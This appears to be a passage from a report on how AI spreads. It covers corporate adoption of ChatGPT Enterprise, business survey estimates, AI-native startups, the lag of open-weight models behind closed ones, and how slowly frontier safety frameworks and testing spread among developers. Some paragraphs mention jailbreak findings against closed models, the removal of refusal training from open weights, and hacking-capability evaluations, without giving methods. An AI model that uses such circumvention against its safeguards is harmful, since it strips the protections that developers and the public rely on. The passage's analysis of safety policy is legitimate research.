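Companies are easier to study than armed forces because thousands of them can buy the same AI product, listed companies publish their accounts, and the seller knows how much each customer uses. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links OpenAI's customer records to the finances of US public companies.

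### Matching customers to company accounts

The study covers organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, a workspace that an employer buys and manages for its staff, between January 2024 and March 2026. An organization counts as an adopter once it has a workspace, even in weeks when nobody uses it. The study excludes use through personal accounts and programs that companies build themselves on OpenAI's models.

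| Sample | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with known job titles, six months after adoption | 1,764 organizations, 17.4 million messages | Which staff use the product |
| Organizations with messages sorted by task | 973 organizations, 8.7 million messages | What staff use it for |
| US public companies | 417 adopters with usage data, 11,784 non-adopters | Which companies adopt, and how much they use |

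For the public companies, the researchers compared a random sample of adopters with all the companies that had no account. They sampled the adopters to avoid disclosing sensitive information about OpenAI's business. Sampling does not distort a comparison between typical adopters and non-adopters, but it lowers every adoption rate. If the sample included half of the adopters, for example, a group with a true adoption rate of 10 percent would appear to have a rate of about 5 percent. The study's percentages therefore indicate which companies adopt more often, not what share of the market has adopted.

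### Large companies adopt more often

| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Staff | 2,934 | 424 |
| Total assets | $4,394 million | $668 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

The median adopter had about eleven times the revenue of the median non-adopter and seven times the staff. Large companies adopt more often even within the same industry. Companies in the top quarter of their industry by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, and those in the top 5 percent were 11.3 points more likely. These gaps are wide because only about 3 percent of companies in the sample are adopters.

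Companies with higher revenue per employee also adopted more often. In most of the comparisons, companies with more buildings and machinery per employee adopted less often, as expected for a product for desk workers.

These results don't fit easily with adoption capacity theory, which predicts that wealth matters little when an innovation is cheap. Firms can use AI without investing in it, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) blog post quoted in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026). If large companies lead anyway, they must have some advantage other than the ability to pay.

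### Overhead spending as a measure of organizational capital

One possible factor is organizational capital. Companies do not report it, so Chatterji and colleagues estimate it from **selling, general and administrative expenses** (SG&A), the overhead costs that accountants record separately from the cost of making a product. SG&A includes management, marketing and much of a company's spending on training and office systems. Some of this spending builds lasting abilities, such as experienced management and effective procedures.

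The researchers therefore add up each company's past SG&A spending and write off 20 percent of the accumulated total every year. If *S* is a year's spending, the stock *K* at the end of year *t* is:

*K*(*t*) = 0.8 × *K*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t*)

A company that spends $10,000 per employee every year eventually reaches a stock of $50,000 per employee, where the 20 percent it writes off each year equals the $10,000 it adds. The study measures this stock in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and adoption in 2024 and 2025. This avoids the circular reasoning Horowitz warned against.

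Companies with a larger stock per employee adopted AI more often. The coefficient is 0.020 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the stock is associated with a probability of adoption about 1.4 percentage points higher (0.020 × ln 2). The estimate controls for industry, year, number of employees, and revenue and assets per employee.

When the researchers left out technology and research-heavy sectors, which include much of manufacturing, the coefficient fell to 0.010 and was no longer statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.007, so the plausible values run from slightly below zero to about 0.024, a range that still includes the original 0.020. The sample is too small to show whether the association holds in the rest of the economy.

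SG&A is also an ambiguous measure. More managers raise SG&A, but in Horowitz's theory extra layers of management reduce organizational capital. A company with high overheads per employee also probably has many people writing reports and answering emails. This leaves the same doubt as the data on suicide bombing about whether the company adopts ChatGPT because it finds change easier or because it has more use for it.

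### Absorptive capacity

Management researchers use a related concept, **absorptive capacity**, which is a firm's ability to recognize, take in and apply useful knowledge from outside. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) takes this definition from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who introduced the term. Absorptive capacity depends largely on what a firm already knows. For example, an insurer needs its own data scientists to judge whether a model assesses claims well. Otherwise it has to trust the seller.

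Absorptive capacity and organizational capital overlap, but a firm can have one without the other. Its engineers may understand a model well while its managers refuse to change anyone's job, or it may reorganize quickly around a model that no one there can evaluate.

Researchers often use research spending as a measure of absorptive capacity. In the ChatGPT data, the coefficient for accumulated research spending per employee is 0.004, or 0.003 without the technology and research-heavy sectors, and both are statistically significant. These coefficients are much smaller than the 0.020 for SG&A, but research spending varies far more because many companies report none. An increase from zero to $50,000 per employee is associated with a rise in adoption of 4.3 percentage points at the first coefficient and 3.2 at the second. Adoption is therefore still linked to research spending outside the technology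 sectors, while its link to SG&A there is uncertain.

Firms get very different results from frontier models, even though almost everyone now has access to them. Costa argues that differences in absorptive capacity must explain this, which goes too far because firms also differ in how much work they have that a model can do. Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services company, and has led projects to install AI at large firms. He divides such a project into six stages, from choosing a model to earning money from it. If 60 percent of the projects that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 5 percent would get through all six. This would match an estimate by MIT's Project NANDA that about 95 percent of corporate pilots had no measurable effect on profits. But Costa's rates are illustrative, so the match is not evidence that his stages are the right ones.

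### Why large companies use less per employee

Larger companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, but among the companies that adopted it, the larger ones had fewer weekly users and messages per employee.

Active ChatGPT users send about the same number of messages whether their company has 500 people or 50,000. The share of employees who use it at all varies more with company size.

Some of that difference would arise even if large companies were no more resistant to change than small ones. Suppose every department has 100 people and a 5 percent chance of wanting ChatGPT Enterprise, and a company buys it as soon as one department wants it. The median non-adopter is about the size of a company with 4 such departments, and the median adopter is about the size of one with 29.

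| | 4 departments | 29 departments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company adopts | 19% | 77% |
| Average share of departments using the product, if the company adopts | 27% | 6% |

The larger company is four times as likely to adopt the product, but the product reaches a much smaller share of the company, even though all the departments behave the same way. This cannot be the whole explanation, because real departments copy one another and follow orders from head office. Large companies may also have more people in shops and warehouses, or give some departments a rival product that OpenAI's records do not cover.

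Horowitz expects older organizations to resist change, and his critics argued that by his own reasoning large ones should too. The largest companies lead in adoption, which counts against a simple version of that claim. The figures for use per employee are consistent with the claim but do not prove it, because the arithmetic above produces the same pattern without any resistance. Most plausibly, buying a chatbot requires little organizational change, while getting most of the staff to use it requires more. Size helps with buying because a large company has more departments that might want the product and more specialists to evaluate it, but it does not help in the same way with persuading the other departments. A better test would follow large and small adopters over time and compare how quickly the share of staff using the product grows.

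The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that had already adopted it by June 2025. In early 2026, growth sped up for old and new customers at the same time. A change that affected all customers, such as better models, is a more likely main cause than each organization's own learning, which should have sped up growth at a similar interval after each purchase.

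Within organizations, the most junior staff were the heaviest users. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same organization, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer than average. This fits Horowitz's view that people with established positions have less reason to welcome a new method, though senior staff may have less drafting to do. The study has no data on how many people each organization employs in each role, so it cannot show whether junior staff are more likely to use ChatGPT at all.

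### What one seller's records leave out

Chatterji and colleagues present these results as associations, not causes. For example, OpenAI may have put more effort into selling to large companies, which would produce the same link between size and adoption even if large and small companies were equally able to absorb AI.

A company without an OpenAI account may use Anthropic, Google or Microsoft instead. The researchers removed known customers of OpenAI's other products from the comparison group, but they could not remove customers of its rivals. If those customers are also large, the true difference in size between companies that use AI and those that don't is wider than the study suggests. The public companies in the data are big by ordinary standards, so the results may not apply to small private firms.

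Three of the study's five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors. OpenAI benefits from the impression that successful companies buy its product. The study also reports results less flattering to OpenAI, including low use per employee at large companies.

### What the business surveys found

Surveys cover every seller's products and many smaller firms, but their estimates of AI use differ widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and found that 78 percent of the American firms used AI.

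| Survey | Who answered | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | American businesses of all sizes | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Reported by Allen | Individuals in the United States, about their work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at American firms | November 2025 | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

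In the Census figure, a two-person shop counts as much as a multinational. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure from 18 to 32 percent for the months around the end of 2025. The Census also asks only about the previous two weeks, while the executives picked from a list of technologies that included robotics and machine learning.

The reported share also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census asked about using AI in "producing goods or services", and the share had reached about 10 percent, according to TechInformed. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share averaged about 18 percent by the end of the year. The jump between the two series came largely from the change of question. In October 2026 an executive order led the Census to change the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

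AI use did grow while the survey question stayed the same. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports Census figures of 17.3 percent of all businesses in November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early autumn 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated averages by business size from the same survey. By early October, 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine employees and 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Large firms lead, as they do in OpenAI's records, but size makes little difference below about 50 employees.

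European data show the same contrast between adopting AI and using it heavily. According to the ECB, more than 70 percent of euro area firms used AI in the last quarter of 2025, but only 7 percent used it intensively. Larger firms were more likely to use AI at all, while intensive use was relatively more common among small ones. These data are useful support for the findings on ChatGPT Enterprise because they come from a central bank and cover all AI products. But the firms judged for themselves what counted as intensive, and a few enthusiasts can make up most of a small firm's staff.

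The surveys also separate age from size, which OpenAI's data do not. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and investing in AI*, found that large firms adopted AI more often, as did young firms. Among British firms, Yotzov and colleagues found lower use at older firms and at firms with older directors. When they considered all the characteristics together, directors' age remained one of the most robust predictors, but they do not list firm age among them. If that holds elsewhere, the people in charge may matter more than the bureaucracy a firm builds up over time.

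*Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes a later ECB paper based on a survey of about 6,000 firms. Those that used little or no AI most often blamed a lack of skills, an obstacle that Horowitz's indicators of organizational capital leave out. About 80 percent of firms underestimated how many of their competitors used AI. In an experiment within the survey, researchers told some of them about competitors' past investment, and those firms raised their own planned investment by nearly 2 percentage points.

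Firms that have adopted AI say it has changed little so far. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Bharier, Etheridge and Morais report that small and medium-sized British firms mostly use generic tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Over half of the firms in their survey used AI in early 2026, up from about a third in 2025. These figures are evidence of wide access and occasional use more than of extensive use within firms.

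### Startups built around AI

A new company can hire and organize with AI in mind from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same age in the same industry. The sample consists of companies from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises startups, and other American companies with venture capital. The AI-native startups were 25 percent smaller. Their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, while their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower. Their hierarchies were also flatter by about half a level of seniority.

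HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the difference in size was 25 percent among the Y Combinator startups but 12 percent in a broader group of tens of thousands of venture-backed companies.

These findings fit the theory's claim that young organizations can adopt a new method with less resistance. But these startups did not have to change, because their founders designed them around AI. They show what a company can look like when it has no old structure to protect, but they are weak evidence about whether a ten-year-old company with 500 employees could become like them.

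Kim and Koning also found that AI-native startups had valuations comparable to those of their larger peers, and infer that each employee creates more value. But a startup's valuation mostly reflects what investors expect it to earn later, and investors have been enthusiastic about AI, so revenue or profit per employee would be better evidence. Kim and Koning attribute much of the difference to AI that startups build into their products, rather than to tools that help staff with existing work, so an established company that gives everyone a chatbot should not expect the same effect.

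### Whether controls on AI trail its use

A firm that uses AI can control the risks by approving each tool before staff rely on it, testing it on the firm's own work, and having a routine for reporting and correcting mistakes. The large business surveys mostly measure AI use, so researchers cannot calculate from them how far these safety practices lag behind it.

Combining a survey of AI use with a separate survey of controls gives only a rough estimate of how many users lack controls. Suppose 70 percent of firms use AI and 40 percent have an approval procedure. The share of users without a procedure could be anywhere from 43 percent, if every firm with a procedure uses AI, to 86 percent, if every non-user has a procedure. Non-users may well have one, because some firms forbid AI until someone has approved it. GAO avoided this problem at the Pentagon by asking each organization about both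 an AI system and its oversight.

Costa cites two findings that suggest companies' safety practices lag behind their use of AI. Only a minority of organizations reported robust AI governance across the enterprise, and most corporate connections to generative AI lacked single sign-on, which requires staff to log in through the company's identity system. Without it, a company finds it harder to limit what each person can see or to cut off someone who has left. Neither finding measures the lag well. A bank that tests every model in its lending department but ignores its marketing department would not have robust governance across the enterprise, even though it controls its most dangerous use. The single sign-on figure counts connections instead of firms, so a few careless companies with many connections could account for much of it.

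A better reason to expect a lag is that staff often start using AI before their employer does. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that workers can use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and that firms can adopt AI when their workers do not use it. A firm cannot test a tool that it does not know its staff are using. When it buys a centrally managed product such as ChatGPT Enterprise, it gains some control over the accounts on the first day. But if its staff had already spent two years pasting company documents into personal accounts, that control arrived two years after they started using AI, even though there was no delay after the purchase.

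Other organizations have held back until they had controls. In the ECB paper, concerns about data privacy and ethics ranked after skills among the reasons for using little or no AI. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in spring 2025 with 15 specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organizations. These organizations used AI mostly for content and data analysis. Where their central mission was at stake, they used it only in pilot projects with extensive human oversight. Some participants said values such as neutrality and community trust were reasons to limit AI or not adopt it.

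Human oversight therefore kept up with their most serious uses of AI. But the sample was only 15 people, 11 of them from environmental organizations, and people responsible for AI may describe the policy more accurately than their colleagues' actual practice. The organizations also sometimes limited their use of AI because they lacked expertise and had fragmented data, and they may drop those limits once they can do more.

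If safety lags most where a capability is cheap to buy but using it safely takes deep organizational change, small firms should have the longest lags, because intensive use is relatively common among them and few can afford a specialist to test models. Costa argues, however, that very small organizations with simple data and few legal obligations have less to control. Both can be right, depending on what a firm uses AI for. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot needs hardly any testing, while a three-person firm that processes medical bills with the same chatbot needs a lot. A survey of controls would therefore need to ask about each firm's uses of AI as well as its number of employees.

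## How fast AI models and safety practices spread among developers

A company that buys an AI model relies partly on the tests the developer ran before selling it. A few developers lead in capability, and several others follow within months. Public documents give rough dates for their models and safety practices, so we can compare how fast the two have spread.

### How far behind the followers are

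A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an **open-weight** model and run it privately. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, its researchers take the best open-weight model available on each day and find the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and they average the daily lags. They test for significance by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating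 both models' scores. If the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, they count it as having caught up with the closed one.

That test is lenient, and the average gap grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. The best closed model was also 8 points ahead on average, and OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month gap therefore does not mean that open models will match today's best closed model in four months.

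Epoch AI's scores also allow rough estimates for individual followers. The table compares each follower's model with an earlier, higher-scoring model from a leading developer.

| Follower's model | Released | Score | Earlier model with a higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), February 2026 | 2 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), November 2025 | 5 months |
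| Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max | April 2026 | 150.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), November 2025 | 5 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (150.0), August 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | OpenAI's o3 (147.3), April 2025 | 7 to 8 months |

Tiny differences in score can change these gaps by months. Alibaba's model scored only 0.2 points more than Z.ai's, but that was enough to pass GPT-5.

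Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Leading closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models.

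For safety, the gap between open-weight and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the average gap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

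AISI warns that these results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The two organizations use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap has started to widen.

### When safety practices reached each developer

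A **frontier safety framework** is a developer's published plan for severe risks. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, and the number was still twelve in December.

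The table's evidence on testing comes mainly from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The table lists the model for which evidence exists, so a developer may have adopted the practice earlier. For instance, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when no company had a framework.

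| Developer | First framework | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | September 2023 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | AISI tested its hacking ability |
| OpenAI (US) | December 2023 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five outside groups |
| Google DeepMind (US and UK) | May 2024 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Paid outside testers |
| Meta (US) | February 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Some, more than before |
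| xAI (US) | February 2025, as a draft | Grok 4.1, November 2025, with large gaps | xAI says it commissioned tests in 2025 |
| Mistral (France) | None by June 2026 | None reported for Mistral Large 3 | Little or no evidence |
| DeepSeek (China) | None by June 2026 | None reported for V4 | AISI tested V4-Pro independently |
| Z.ai (China) | None by June 2026 | No details for GLM-5, February 2026 | AISI tested GLM-5.2 independently |
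| Alibaba (China) | None by June 2026 | None reported for Qwen 3.5 Max | Little or no evidence |

OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind eight months after, and Meta and xAI about seventeen months after. The other four developers still had not published one more than two and a half years after Anthropic, although the three Chinese companies among them were only five to eight months behind in capability. By this measure, the safety practice has spread much more slowly than the capability, except among the three leaders.

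Meta and xAI both published safety policies in the month of the Paris deadline, which suggests that a dated public promise can speed up publication. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu) among the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish one and had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear among the signatories.

### What the scorecard can establish

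For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and each company's score is the average of the experts' grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 0.9. Meta had improved since the previous edition in December 2025, while xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had declined.

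The index relies mostly on what companies publish, so it cannot distinguish a developer that tests without publishing the results from one that does not test. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and all four finished in the lower half. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts have strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can build in their own controls. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, but it does not explain the lack of published tests, because a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release whatever its customers do later.

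Companies' own accounts of their progress are even weaker evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records xAI as having "substantially implemented" its framework. The following year, reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model.

Even the leaders' safety practices have gaps. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model the institute examined. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, so a safety practice can lapse from one model to the next.

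Outside evaluations are often not fully independent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind paid its outside testers and let them choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use". Operational use begins when a developer's own staff start using a model for their daily work, so the safety lag is above zero if testing finishes after that point, even if every test is complete by the public release. Other developers have not disclosed enough to calculate this lag.

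### Why models spread more easily than tests

Training a frontier model from scratch is very expensive, but a developer that is behind can take shortcuts. It can build on a downloaded model, hire a rival's engineers, or **distil** a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs.

Testing has no equivalent shortcut. Good results for one model do not establish that another is safe, so each developer has to repeat the work. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test how much the model could help someone make a weapon. Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and only the developer of a closed model can supply one. Someone then has to interpret the results, and Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's threshold for helping with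 known chemical and biological weapons. Such judgements rely partly on tacit knowledge, as judgements about nuclear safety devices do.

Safeguards are easy to lose when a model spreads. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them and ban users. A developer can do none of this once people run a model on their own computers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but users with the parameters can often reverse this training.

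The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a comparison by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks but refused no dangerous requests. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Researchers at Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a developer can repair a closed model for all its users at once, which is impossible with an open model because nobody can recall the copies already released.

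AISI treats the capability gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. If a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders may have only four to seven months before the same ability is available without safeguards. That ability will also be cheap for attackers to use. At the developers' list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

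Open weights make outside evaluation easier. AISI could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without relying on their developers for access, and any university with enough computing power could do the same. But these tests come after release, when it is too late to withhold the model.

### Rivalry and the temptation to skip tests

Developers that know how to test their models may still decide that testing would delay them too much. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, made this argument about armed forces in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

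Scharre denies that countries are in an AI arms race. By one standard definition, rivals in an arms race increase their military spending by more than 10 percent a year in response to each other. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. But he thinks believing in a race can be dangerous even if there isn't one, because each side may cut its testing short for fear that the other will field AI first. Both may then end up with systems that fail.

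One of his examples is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case is good evidence that time pressure leads to skipped tests, but weak evidence that the pressure usually comes from international competition.

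*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, uses a mathematical model to examine when competitors would take such risks. Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive advantage. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, use a safer version of the technology, or use a more powerful one. The more powerful version improves the state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. "Enmity" measures how bad each state considers the other's victory.

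A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Suppose a disaster costs a state 100 and its rival's victory costs it *E*. Waiting is safe, while cutting corners carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, an expected cost of 10. The state gains from cutting corners if:

*E* × (rival's chance of winning if the state waits − rival's chance if it cuts corners) > 10

| The state's position | Rival wins if the state waits | Rival wins if it cuts corners | *E* above which it cuts corners |
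|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 95% | 81% | about 71 |
| Close behind | 90% | 45% | about 22 |
| Level | 50% | 27% | about 43 |

If enmity (*E*) is 30, a state cuts corners on safety only when it is close behind. When it is far behind, it has little chance of winning even if it takes the risk, and when it is level, it has a good chance without doing so. At high enmity, the shared danger can therefore fall when a capable laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues find the opposite at moderate enmity, because the laggard would have waited while it was behind, and the danger grows once it draws level.

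Safety research can also backfire in their model. Suppose it halves the risk of disaster from 10 to 5 percent. A state far behind, with an *E* of 60, would have waited before but now cuts corners, so the risk it creates rises from zero to 5 percent. A state that was already cutting corners becomes safer. In the full model, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough.

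AI developers differ from these two states. There are more than two developers, and their leads have lasted only months, so no single release has decided the contest. Courts and customers can also punish a company after an accident. The model applies best when one developer considers another's success a disaster.

The developers that publish the least about their testing are all followers, as the model would predict for capable laggards. But they may have fewer staff to do testing, or disclose less of the testing they do. Meta, which was only two months behind in capability, improved its safety grade.

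The leading companies' policies are better evidence that rivalry matters. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some now make their response depend on what competitors do. Anthropic replaced its promise of a unilateral pause in version 3.0 of its framework, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the index's graders, concluded that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two months after weakening its promise, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. A company with a weaker promise may still act cautiously, but outsiders have less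 reason to expect it to.

Khlaaf and West (2025) criticize the frameworks themselves in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that talk of an arms race has let AI companies decide how much risk the public should bear, using looser standards than established safety engineering. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an explicit upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and society should decide what level is acceptable.

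Such a limit is harder to set for a general-purpose model, whose risks depend on how people use it. But the AI Safety Index's reviewers found that the companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers, which supports part of the criticism. If Khlaaf and West are right, counting published frameworks overstates how far good safety practice has spread.

### Publication, customers and law

Several things help safety practices spread. Developers often publish their safety methods, and METR offers draft frameworks that a smaller company can adapt. Mistral, which has no framework of its own, has released a small open-weight model that screens text and images for harmful content. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organizations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that adoption is not keeping pace with the deployment of AI.

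Customers have good reason to demand reliable products, so developers that want their business have to test for ordinary mistakes. The Future of Life Institute accepts that market forces are often enough to handle such routine risks. But a bank that buys a chatbot gains little from tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus. Customer demand is therefore likely to spread reliability tests but not tests for this kind of misuse.

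A law can make many developers adopt a practice on the same day. New York, California and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the first two, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Takes effect | Notable requirements |
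|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
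| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

All three also require a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A company could comply with that last requirement by reporting that none did. The Illinois audits are the first of these duties to require independent scrutiny.

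The laws may already have had some effect. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks. But all five already had frameworks, so this did not spread the practice to new developers.

California's definition of a frontier developer may also leave out some of the followers. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 range from 4.2 to 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about one-twentieth of that. Newer models may have used more, but a developer that reaches the same capability with less computing, for example by distilling a rival's model, can stay below the threshold. In that case, the law would not cover the developers that have been slowest to adopt the safety practice.

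Chinese regulation is further evidence that law can spread safety practices. Providers of public AI services in China must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launch and label AI-generated content. The rules mainly address political content and social stability. As of June 2026, no binding national rule explicitly covered frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

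## A forecast of which states and firms can field frontier AI

A few developers train frontier models, and nearly everyone else rents or downloads them. The number of states and firms that put these models into routine use by the end of 2028 will depend on the cost of doing so and how much these organizations have to change.

### Horowitz's two scenarios

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz described two ways that military AI might spread. If armed forces use much the same AI as civilians, it should spread quickly, because companies sell it abroad and rivals copy whatever is profitable. No state could then stay ahead in quality for long, so armed forces would compete on numbers and organization. Horowitz's example is the Battle of France in 1940. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out how to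 combine them in a fast attack.

If the most important military AI has no civilian counterpart, early leaders should keep their advantage. Software that coordinates an entire battle has no obvious commercial equivalent, so rivals would have to steal it or imitate what they could observe. Even image recognition, which shops and phone makers also use, needs extra protection against hacking and deception in war. The competition would then stay mainly among the United States, China and Russia, though their order could change.

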